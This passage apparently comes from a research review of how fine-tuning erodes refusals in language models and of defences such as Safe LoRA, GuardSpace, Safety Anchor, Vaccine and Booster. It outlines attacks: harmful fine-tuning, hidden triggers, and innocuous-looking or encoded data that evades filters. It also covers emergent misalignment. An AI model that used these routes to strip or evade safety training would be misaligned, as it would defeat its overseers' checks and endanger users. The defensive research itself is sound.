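The near-perfect AUROC at the request's last token comes from an easy test, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. The probes could partly rely on differences between the datasets, as in the experiments of Wang, Wei and colleagues. A probe that recognised a dataset's style could also keep working after fine-tuning, which would not show that the model still represented anything about harm. Cao and colleagues found the same results on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal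 word counts, so length does not explain the results, but style still could.

They therefore tested the probes on new sources. In the aligned models, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 for separating new harmful requests from ordinary ones, and 0.67 to 0.93 for separating them from OR-Bench's hard subset. After fine-tuning that weakened refusal, the request readout kept a median of 84% of its separation on new sources, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.07. There was less information to begin with on these sources, and although most of it survived, the claim that fine-tuning leaves it untouched does not hold here.

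At the thresholds set on the original data, the two positions made opposite kinds of error in the aligned models:

| Requests flagged | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen harmful requests | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset | 1–6% | 47–83% |

Models tend to refuse the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, so the many false alarms at the template's last token fit the view that activations there reflect the model's inclination to refuse. Detection at the request's last token avoids nearly all of these false alarms but misses about half to three quarters of the harmful requests.

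Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor at the request's last token, calibrated on the aligned model, keeps working after harmless fine-tuning. Their results on familiar requests reasonably support this. On unfamiliar requests, the monitor would need a better threshold or more varied training data even before fine-tuning.

### Forgetting, conflicting gradients or routing

After fine-tuning, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token did not fall most in the models that complied most. This is strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning removes information about which requests are harmful, for the blatant requests tested. Fine-tuning could still remove what a model has learned about how to respond to a harmful request. This is close to what researchers call the routing account, in which the model still represents the request as harmful, but later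 computation no longer turns that information into a refusal.

Roh and colleagues describe the same split in audio models, where harmful content remained detectable after fine-tuning but refusals failed. Part of this result was guaranteed because they did not fine-tune the network that processes the sound. They also say that fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in text models, but the results from the 138 models contradict this.

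Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case for routing. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its original form and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained each version for five epochs on 100 Alpaca examples and measured attack success on a benchmark from Qi's team. The last column shows MMLU accuracy before and after training all the weights.

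| Model | Attack success before | After training all weights | After LoRA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6% | 75% | 2% | 69% → 55% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 25% | 66% → 52% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 60% | 11% | 63% → 47% |
| Qwen, original | 7% | 64% | 5% | 74% → 70% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72% | 0% | 74% → 71% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 68% | 3% | 74% → 69% |

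Extra safety training gave little protection when fine-tuning changed all the weights. A Llama model aligned with DPO fared no better, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 67%. LoRA weakened safety much less at this dataset size, but with 5,000 Alpaca examples the rates for the three Llama versions in the table reached 31% to 59%.

The paper describes the accompanying loss of utility as mild, which is reasonable for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and after 5,000 its accuracy was 28% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. These settings are much harsher than a competent company would choose, so the 85.7% is better read as a warning about full fine-tuning at such settings than as a typical result.

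Many researchers had blamed the loss of safety on conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. On this account, the damage comes from a few harmless examples that push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo and colleagues used two methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After fine-tuning on these, attacks on Llama still succeeded 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflict therefore affects how much damage occurs, but removing the most conflicting examples does not prevent it. The selected examples may still conflict with safety, however, because the whole dataset may do so to some degree.

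Training on GSM8K and MedQA also moved the activations at the template's last token considerably, yet refusals nearly always survived. This suggests that general drift in the weights is not enough to break refusals, contrary to what Guo and colleagues conclude. The content of the training data must matter too, at least for LoRA. Cao and colleagues did not train all the weights on either dataset.

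### Evidence from the last layers

To find where the damage occurs, Guo and colleagues measured sharpness, which is how sensitive an answer's probability is to the most damaging small change in a block of weights. In one part of Llama's last layer, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples multiplied sharpness by 11.2 for refusals but by only 1.2 for answers to science questions. They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning disrupts a fragile output pathway.

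The change in sharpness could instead result from weaker refusals. The measure uses squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which are small when the model gives that refusal a high probability. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the squared gradient becomes 100 times as large. Any change that made refusals less likely, wherever it occurred, would therefore tend to increase their measured sharpness.

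Guo and colleagues also took the aligned model's activation at the position where the answer begins and put it into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. They measured the margin by which the scores of refusing words exceeded those of complying words. Replacing the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin, and the reverse swap removed the margin from the aligned model.

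This is weaker evidence for a fault in the last layer than it seems. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into scores for the next token, so copying the aligned model's final activation should restore almost all of its preference for refusing even if the damage began much earlier. Cao and colleagues found divergence in the middle layers, which suggests that the damage often begins well before the last layer.

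A third measurement supports routing more directly. Guo and colleagues converted the activations at intermediate layers into word scores, as if each layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusing words still rose through the later layers, but those of complying words rose earlier and ended higher. Something that favours refusal evidently survived fine-tuning but was outweighed by a stronger push towards helping. This also fits the second explanation Qi's team proposed, a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

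Refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce attack success to 0%. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.85% in the Llama model trained with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the one trained with 10,000.

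Such quick recovery is easier to explain if the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it does not prove that the model does. An answer that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request, and ten examples might teach a model to refuse almost everything. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests mostly held up after the safety examples, but those tests do not measure whether the repaired model started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

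## Trials of defences that protect chosen directions during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning weakens refusals but leaves most of the model's information about harm in place, restricting how training can change the model might prevent this. Several defences select directions in the weights or activations and limit change along them. All of them depend on whoever runs the training to apply them. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do so, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave them out.

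### Projecting the weight update

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early defence that edits the model after training. For each layer, it subtracts the base weights from the aligned weights to get V, the same difference that Ponkshe and colleagues later analysed. It then multiplies the LoRA update by a matrix built from V. If the result points in a very different direction from the original update, it replaces the update. Hsu and colleagues reasoned that updates far from the alignment directions are the dangerous ones.

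In their most realistic test, they trained Llama 2 on 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 3% to 45%. Replacing the updates in seven layers lowered the rate to 9%. The overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries, which had been 34% before training, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. In another test, they trained on harmful examples alone and replaced the update in every layer. This returned the model almost exactly to its original state, with the same attack success rate of 3.03% and a score for general answers of 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 originally.

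The recovery may be so complete because Safe LoRA shrinks the update almost to nothing. By default, it multiplies the update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Unlike a true projection, this also rescales the update, by an average factor of ‖V‖/4,096 over the 4,096 output directions. If ‖V‖ were 10, the average factor would be about 0.2%, and an update spread evenly over those directions would almost disappear. Deleting a harmful update also makes a model safe, so a useful control would delete the update in the same layers to test whether the alignment directions add anything.

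Hsu and colleagues also tested the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The matrices they edited in Llama 2 are square. For a square V, this formula equals the identity matrix whenever the inverse exists, so the projection should have changed nothing. But it restored most of the model's safety, which suggests that the computed inverse was inaccurate.

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) instead apply a projection during training. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and find the 32 directions with the most energy in each layer's output. A fixed matrix then removes those directions from the LoRA adapter's output. Training can still change how the model processes a harmful prompt, but only along the thousands of remaining directions.

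After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 23.7% of AdvBench requests with ordinary LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11.7% and 2.9%. The protected directions came from other AdvBench requests, so these results did not test unfamiliar kinds of harm. In a separate test on commonsense questions, SaLoRA was more accurate than LoRA only when the adapter started from weights chosen for the task. Otherwise it was less accurate, and Li, Si and colleagues suggest that SaLoRA's projection had made training harder.

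### How GuardSpace protects harmful prompts

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, trains only selected weight components and uses a projector to limit how training changes the model's responses to harmful prompts.

To choose the components, it runs 520 AdvBench prompts through the aligned model. For each weight matrix W, it collects the input activations as the columns of a matrix X and computes C = XXᵀ. It then applies singular value decomposition to WC:

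WC = UΣVᵀ, so that W = UΣVᵀC⁻¹

(Here V is part of the decomposition, not the weight difference in Safe LoRA.) Multiplying by C gives more weight to input directions that are prominent in harmful prompts. The components with the largest singular values therefore contribute most to the layer's response to those prompts, and GuardSpace freezes them. It uses the 128 components with the smallest singular values to initialise a trainable adapter BA, whose starting matrices are B₀ and A₀.

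The projector, P, comes from a second set of 520 harmful prompts. GuardSpace constructs it as AlphaSteer does, but from harmful activations instead of harmless ones. During training, the layer computes

(W − B₀A₀P)x + BAPx

When training starts, B = B₀ and A = A₀, so the adapter terms cancel and the layer outputs Wx, as before. If x is an activation from one of the harmful prompts used to build P, then Px = 0 and the layer still outputs Wx, however B and A change during training. If every layer has such a projector, the activations for these prompts stay the same throughout the model, and so do the probabilities for the first token of its answer.

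This guarantee applies only to the prompts used to build P, and later answer tokens produce activations that those prompts may not cover. The null space is also probably approximate, like AlphaSteer's. The paper describes keeping only directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero, but with 520 prompts there are probably none, so the software presumably treated small eigenvalues as zero.

An ablation that removed one part of the defence at a time shows which part matters. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 90% from GSM8K and 10% harmful. The harmful score is the share of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

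| Adapter's starting values | Projector | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in ordinary LoRA | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Zero, as in ordinary LoRA | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Components with the smallest singular values | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Components with the smallest singular values | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Removing the projector from the full method raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy changed little, from 28.0% to 28.6%. Almost all of the protection therefore came from the projector. Training only the supposedly safety-irrelevant components did little for safety by itself, though it may have helped the model learn mathematics.

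The projector must be built from enough harmful prompts to work well. With 120 prompts, the harmful score was 24.8%, and with more than 220 it settled at 4% to 6%. Prompts from three sources all worked, which is some evidence that the protection extends to requests unlike those used to build the projector.

### The cost of overlap

A projector that removes harmful activations also removes whatever harmless activations share with them. As an invented example, suppose P removes a single direction u, and a task input x of length one has a cosine of 0.8 with u. Then x has a component of 0.8 along u and a component of 0.6 at right angles to it. After projection only the second remains, with an energy of

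1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The adapter receives 36% of the input's energy, which also slows learning. In a single linear layer, one step of gradient descent changes the output for x by 36% as much as it would without the projector, because the shortened input reduces both the weight update and its effect on the output. The share is 75% at a cosine of 0.5 and 2% at 0.99.

The effect of the lost energy on accuracy depends on what the task needs. If the remaining 36% contains it, the adapter can compensate with weights about 1.7 times as large, but larger weights also magnify any leakage onto new harmful prompts, which never lie entirely within the protected directions. If the task depends on the part that P removes, larger weights cannot recover it.

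The GSM8K ablation shows no clear harm of this kind, which is unsurprising because school mathematics has little in common with AdvBench requests. Training a security company's model to analyse malware would be a much harder test. In the extreme case, if a task prompt had the same activations as a protected harmful prompt, the adapter could not change how the answer begins.

### Holding activations in place

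Other defences let the weights change freely but penalise changes in selected activations. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the refusal direction at several points during fine-tuning and found that it rotated away from its original orientation, most sharply in the first epoch (pass over the data). The direction was measured at the last token of the prompt, where Cao and colleagues later found the activations for harmful requests drifting towards those for harmless ones.

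To limit this drift, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + α Σ |r · h − r · h₀|

Here h is the current activation at an answer token, h₀ is the activation at that token before fine-tuning, and r is the original refusal direction. The sum covers every layer and every answer token in the training data. The penalty fixes only one number per activation, so fine-tuning can still change the activation in all other directions.

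The researchers trained three models on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. The figures below are average attack success rates across two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
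| Strong penalty in the early epochs only | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

In all of these versions, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. A strong penalty throughout training improved safety more than a light one, but the models learned less, so Du and colleagues removed it after the early epochs. When they added 100 harmful examples to Llama 2's training data, attack success was 15% with the best version, compared with 67% for ordinary fine-tuning.

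Du and colleagues conclude that drift in the refusal direction is one cause of the safety loss. The penalty reduced both the drift and the safety loss, which supports a causal link, but it also restricted other changes that could affect safety. Safety examples alone reduced Llama 2's attack success rate to 35%, so the penalty adds protection beyond those examples. However, the attack success rate counts answers that lack preset refusal phrases, so it would not show whether a model also begins to refuse harmless requests.

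Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, instead try to keep the model's activations on a few harmful prompts from changing. Before training, they record the last layer's activation at each prompt's last token. During training, they add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current and recorded activations. Because this activation determines how the answer begins, keeping it close to its recorded value should preserve the opening of a refusal.

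After 20 epochs of training on four tasks with 10% harmful data, Llama-3.1-8B had an average harmful score of 70.7% without a defence and 5.7% with eight anchor prompts. Average task performance was 78.1% without the defence and 78.2% with it. Even one anchor reduced the harmful score to about 6% in the test on film reviews. In a test with a hidden trigger, the harmful training examples taught the model to comply only if a request ended in a particular word. The anchored model gave harmful answers to 4.7% of triggered requests, compared with 65.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

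The choice of layer had a large effect. When Lu and colleagues anchored any one of the intermediate layers they tried, the harmful score stayed above 50%, because later layers could still learn to produce compliant answers. The penalty used by Du and colleagues, by contrast, worked better on all layers than on the last layer alone. These results are compatible because Lu and colleagues fix the entire final activation on harmful prompts, while Du and colleagues fix one component of it, mainly on harmless training examples.

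One anchor can protect many requests if harmful requests have similar final activations. In the original model, the average squared distance from the anchor, a question about making a bomb, was about 2.5 for unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for film-review prompts. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects have more in common with requests for bombs than film reviews do, so they could be much closer to the anchor. The penalty could then preserve or even strengthen refusals of them. One of the 24 candidate anchors asks for the easiest way to put a horse out of its misery, which a horse owner might reasonably want to know.

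### Fine-tuning guard models

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* applies a similar penalty to guard models, which screen requests sent to another model. The researchers trained three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, with and without a penalty on changes along 32 chosen activation directions. The penalty uses a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts and becomes stronger when the task and safety gradients conflict.

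The largest effect was in Granite Guardian, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% without the penalty and to 75% with it. Each rate comes from only 20 harmful prompts. After training without the penalty, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations were both reported as 0.00. Ordinary learning would be unlikely to produce exact zeros on both measures. Activations that had all become zero would explain them, so a numerical failure may have broken the model.

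Keyword-based refusal rates are also a poor measure of guard models, which normally output a safety label. LlamaGuard's refusal rate rose from 5% before training to 15% afterwards, and most outputs were counted as ambiguous in both cases. Testing whether the guard still labelled requests correctly would be much more informative.

The evidence for WildGuard is better, because it covers four standard sets of harmful requests and another model judged the answers. Overall attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary training, but was only 3.6% with the penalty. But the penalty hardly reduced movement within the protected directions, from 17.21 to 17.17, so the improvement probably did not come from holding activations in place. The paper's results tables do not report performance on the new task, so they do not show whether the penalty reduced it.

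The method's formula weights each protected direction by the direction's energy, although the paper calls this weight Fisher information. Large activations therefore get more protection whether or not the model's decisions depend on them.

### Steering during training

Steering can also reduce the pressure on the weights to change. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this approach, called preventative steering, in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or making things up. The trainer adds the *unwanted* trait's vector while the model learns, then removes it before deployment.

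*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to build a vector for an "evil" trait. The model answers the same questions under instructions to be evil and under a neutral instruction to be helpful. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep pairs in which only the answer given under the evil instructions shows the trait. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. During fine-tuning, the researchers add this vector to the output of one layer and train only a LoRA adapter.

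According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with the vector added, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose a dataset would raise a model's average score along the evil direction from 0 to 5. If the trainer adds 5 during training, the activations already fit that part of the data, so the weights should change little in that direction, and the score returns to 0 when the trainer removes the vector. If the trainer adds only 3, the weights may supply the other 2, and that change will remain after the trainer removes the vector.

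*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that Chen and Arditi favoured the method because it preserved the model's capabilities, but that they did not test its effect on refusals. The method could affect refusals because vectors for personality traits can overlap with the refusal direction, as the inference-time experiments of Li, Fastowski and colleagues showed. The paper tests for this in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using three safety benchmarks.

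*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares preventative steering, at strengths of 1 and 5, with other ways of controlling what a model learns from its training data, across nine training setups. It measures both the wanted and unwanted traits. This matters because a vector that also represents part of the intended skill could prevent the model from learning that skill, even if the model kept its general capabilities.

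### Comparing the test conditions

The defences faced very different amounts of harmful data, different tasks and different safety tests.

| Trial | Training task | Share of harmful data | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Conversation summaries, Alpaca, or harmful data alone | 9%, 0% or 100% | 330 plain requests |
| Li, Si and colleagues | Alpaca, commonsense questions | 0% | Held-out AdvBench requests |
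| *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* | Film reviews, news topics, GSM8K | 0–20%, usually 10% | Unseen malicious prompts |
| Du and colleagues | Reasoning with Alpaca, or GSM8K | 0% or 0.6% | Plain requests and four attacks |
| Lu and colleagues | Film reviews, news topics, GSM8K, general instructions | 5–30%, usually 10% | 1,000 BeaverTails requests |
| *When Safety Geometry Collapses* | Alpaca | 0% | 20 requests, plus four benchmarks for WildGuard |

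These differences can matter more than the choice of defence. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with no harmful data, the GuardSpace researchers measured a harmful score of 8.8%, while Du and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 51.4%. Du and colleagues used a higher learning rate, included attacks and scored answers by refusal phrases. A defence that scored 5% in one paper may therefore be no better than one that scored 15% in another.

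Comparisons within a single paper are fairer. GuardSpace trained three models on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives the harmful score, then GSM8K accuracy.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4%, 13.8% | 4.8%, 49.0% | 2.0%, 77.2% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0%, 23.8% | 30.0%, 66.4% | 50.0%, 69.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0%, 23.6% | 10.4%, 50.4% | 6.0%, 77.0% |
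| GuardSpace | 3.6%, 28.0% | 3.2%, 65.4% | 2.8%, 70.2% |

GuardSpace gave the best combination of safety and mathematical accuracy in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, fine-tuning reduced accuracy with or without GuardSpace, and the original model was also safer. Safe LoRA left Qwen and Gemma with almost their original accuracy, as one would expect if it erased most of the fine-tuning update, but Llama's accuracy did not stay close to its original level.

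GuardSpace also kept Llama's harmful scores between 1.2% and 3.6% when the share of harmful data in the training set varied from 0% to 20%. Under ordinary LoRA, the score was 56% with 10% harmful data, 34% with 15% and 60% with 20%. More harmful data would not normally make a model safer, so the drop at 15% probably means that results vary a lot between runs, and small differences between defences are weak evidence that one works better.

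The older defences have done much worse in independent tests than in the original ones. In Du and colleagues' tests on reasoning data, Safe LoRA only reduced the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 61% to 43%, and it lost over a third of the accuracy gained from training. The GuardSpace researchers tried to reproduce SaLoRA, but it did worse than all their other baselines, so they left it out of the comparison. The newer defences could also do worse when other researchers test them.

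Training length also affects whether a defence holds. When GuardSpace was tested without its projector, the attack success rate on one benchmark stayed fairly low for several epochs before exceeding 20%. Lu and colleagues found that several earlier defences failed within ten epochs of training on partly harmful data, while theirs still worked after 50. SaLoRA's main safety test lasted only one epoch, which is too short to reveal a failure that appears later.

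### Protection without a separate safety subspace

These successes are compatible with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that no subspace of the weights governs safety alone, because preserving a model's outputs on a set of harmful prompts does not require isolating safety in the weights. GuardSpace's projector protects everything the model computes for those prompts, including how it represents their grammar and subject matter as well as the refusal. The protected directions can also serve mathematics or ordinary conversation, as long as the adapter has enough other directions to learn new tasks.

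The GuardSpace ablation supports this explanation. Selecting weight components that seemed irrelevant to safety left a harmful score of 52%, while preserving the response to harmful inputs reduced it to about 5%, even with standard LoRA initialization. Lu and colleagues also found that harmful training can succeed through many nearly unrelated weight changes, so harmful updates are not confined to one weight subspace. Their defence doesn't need to find such a subspace because it keeps the result of the model's computation constant on a few harmful prompts.

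The results for activations are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues improved safety by protecting a single refusal direction, but their largest improvement in Llama 3 came from adding safety examples, which reduced attack success from 38% to 9%. Their results therefore may not show that safety has a distinct place in the activations. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while penalising changes in its activations across all layers, the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%, even though the average distance the activations moved barely changed. Safety seems to depend more on which activations move, and on which prompts, than on how far they move overall.

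This explanation also implies that the defences should interfere with some legitimate training. For example, a shop might fine-tune a model to answer its security staff's questions about shoplifting, including some that the original model wrongly refuses. If those questions resemble the protected harmful prompts, GuardSpace would limit what the model could learn from the shop's answers, and Safety Anchor would pull its responses back towards refusal. None of these trials measured refusals of such borderline requests after training.

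## Trials of defences that change the data, the objective or the model

A company that fine-tunes models can also use defences that do not depend on finding directions to protect. It can harden the aligned model before fine-tuning, control the training data, add safety terms to the training objective, repair the model after fine-tuning, or change the prompt at deployment.

These defences address two different problems. In accidental loss, a customer trains a model on harmless data at ordinary settings, and its refusals weaken as a side effect. In deliberate harmful training, someone chooses data to remove the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can also choose the learning rate and keep training until it works. Success against one problem is little evidence of success against the other. A filter for harmful examples has nothing to remove in the accidental case, while a defence that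 only slows the damage could protect an ordinary customer but force an attacker to train for just a few more hours. Most of the 2026 trials tested deliberate training.

### Hardening the aligned model

Hardening happens before anyone fine-tunes the model, so developers of open-weight models can use it even though they have no control over later training. Vaccine, a method from 2024, trains a model to keep refusing when its activations shift. For each example with a safe answer, it computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the outputs of the attention modules, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. It then adds the shift

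δ = ρ g / ‖g‖

to those outputs, where ρ sets the size. To a first approximation, no other shift of that size makes the safe answer less likely. A model that gives the safe answer anyway should also tolerate other shifts of up to that size, including those that fine-tuning causes.

During alignment, Booster (2025) simulates an attack on the model's weights by taking one small training step on harmful examples. It measures how far this step lowers the harmful loss, the model's average error in predicting harmful answers. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, Booster adds 0.5λ to the training loss, where λ is a constant, and then undoes the step. The resulting weights should make the harmful loss fall slowly if someone later trains the model on harmful examples. TAR (2025) simulates longer attacks and trains the model to resist them.

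Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine and Booster in one procedure. They aligned Llama-2-7B with each method, attacked each version by training it on 500 harmful examples, and tested it on ten harmful prompts that every version had refused before the attack.

| Defence | Prompts refused after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
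| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both, first run | 20% | 0.315 |
| Both, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

The combination had the best scores from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates how harmful a text is. But refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points between two runs of the same method, so the gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. The trial also didn't include an undefended model or measure utility, so it doesn't show how much any of these defences helps or how much it reduces utility.

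Hardening has performed poorly in larger tests. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six hardening defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models. They then trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. A classifier scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it was at release, but some increases were as small as 0.022, so this alone is weak evidence that the defences failed. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527, and the undefended version finished with 0.528. The score of Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its accuracy on general tests improved.

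The VAA defence kept the Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout, but it had already reduced the model's general accuracy from 66% to 43% before the attack began.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defences fail because each is designed to resist only a limited attack. Vaccine is designed for shifts up to a certain size and Booster for one training step, and an attacker can exceed both limits by training for longer.

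### Hardening under accidental and deliberate training

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested harmless and malicious training separately. They tried 40 training settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Harm scores again run from 0 to 1.

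Researchers applied seven hardening defences to three models of 8 billion parameters. With Booster and three other defences, the average harm score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine, a later version of Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to under 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten options, yet their average harm score after attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect in the other two models. The TAR-defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers released scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

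Hardening did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings against this attack. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Booster could be useful to a company that limits how long its customers train and expects a few harmful examples in their data. Against the full attack, the tuned versions had harm scores of at least 0.82.

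CRL is a defence that trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless requests apart. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the average harm score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but the score after malicious training was 0.85 with or without it. Defences therefore need separate tests against harmless and malicious training. The scores for harmless training are closer to a worst case than to a typical accident, because they come from a search for the training settings that did the most damage.

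### Screening the training data

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can filter harmful examples out of its customers' data. This is a sensible precaution against openly harmful data, but it can miss examples with harmless text that weaken the model's refusals, because the filter checks only the text, not how training on it changes the model.

Suppose r is the model's log-odds of refusing some harmful request. A small training step on one example, with loss L and learning rate η, changes r by approximately

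−η ∇L · ∇r

where ∇L and ∇r are the gradients of L and r with respect to the model's weights. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the example looks harmful. A cheerful answer to a harmless question can lower r if it pushes the weights in the same direction as compliance would.

The effects also add up. In a hypothetical case, each of 1,600 harmless examples lowers r by 0.0025, so together they lower it by 4. For a request that starts with log-odds of 4, the chance of refusal falls from 98% to 50%. No single example has a noticeable effect, so a filter that checks examples one at a time could pass all of them.

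Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety much more than others when used for fine-tuning. In 2024, He and colleagues searched harmless datasets for examples whose activations or gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues recount that fine-tuning on the selected examples weakened safety. *GradShield* (2026) cites a related finding that 100 outlying examples from harmless datasets can be enough to weaken it. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), such examples are harder to keep out of training data than openly harmful ones because they can evade toxicity detectors.

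A provider could use the same measurements to remove the riskiest examples, but a similar selection by Guo and colleagues reduced the damage without eliminating it. The riskiest examples also differ between models, as Roh and colleagues found with audio, so a provider would have to repeat the selection for each model. A strict filter would also remove the questions about theft that a shop most needs its model to learn from.

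Attackers can design training data to pass inspection. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe attacks that encode harmful examples so that each one looks innocuous. They also describe an attack that uses only harmless requests, paired with answers that first refuse and then comply, which teaches the model to continue past a refusal.

### Mixing in safe examples

A provider can add data instead of removing it, such as examples of refusals. In experiments by Du and colleagues, these examples reduced attack success even without a penalty on activations. The provider has to choose their number and type carefully, since a model trained on too many refusals might also refuse harmless requests.

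Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared mixing with several other methods on a related problem, emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked it general questions. They did not measure whether it refused harmful requests.

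They tried adding harmless examples equal to 5% of the original data. In one version they picked these at random, and in another they gave each candidate the score

s = (L′ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

Here L₀ is the aligned model's average loss per token on the example's answer, L′ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high-scoring answer is much less likely under the misaligned models than under the aligned one, so training on it should move the model back towards alignment. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals. The researchers left these out because training on them made the model less coherent.

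The comparison also included a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities (the KL penalty), a penalty on changes in its activations, preventative steering, and inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for the bad behaviour during training. The first two columns show averages over the four kinds of bad training data. The last two show results from separate harmless tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, and GSM8K with reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-parameter model.

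| Method | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18% | 30% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1% | 0% | 88% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 18% | 29% | not tested |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4% | 35% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14% | 35% | 91% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18% | 29% | 91% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13% | 36% | not tested |

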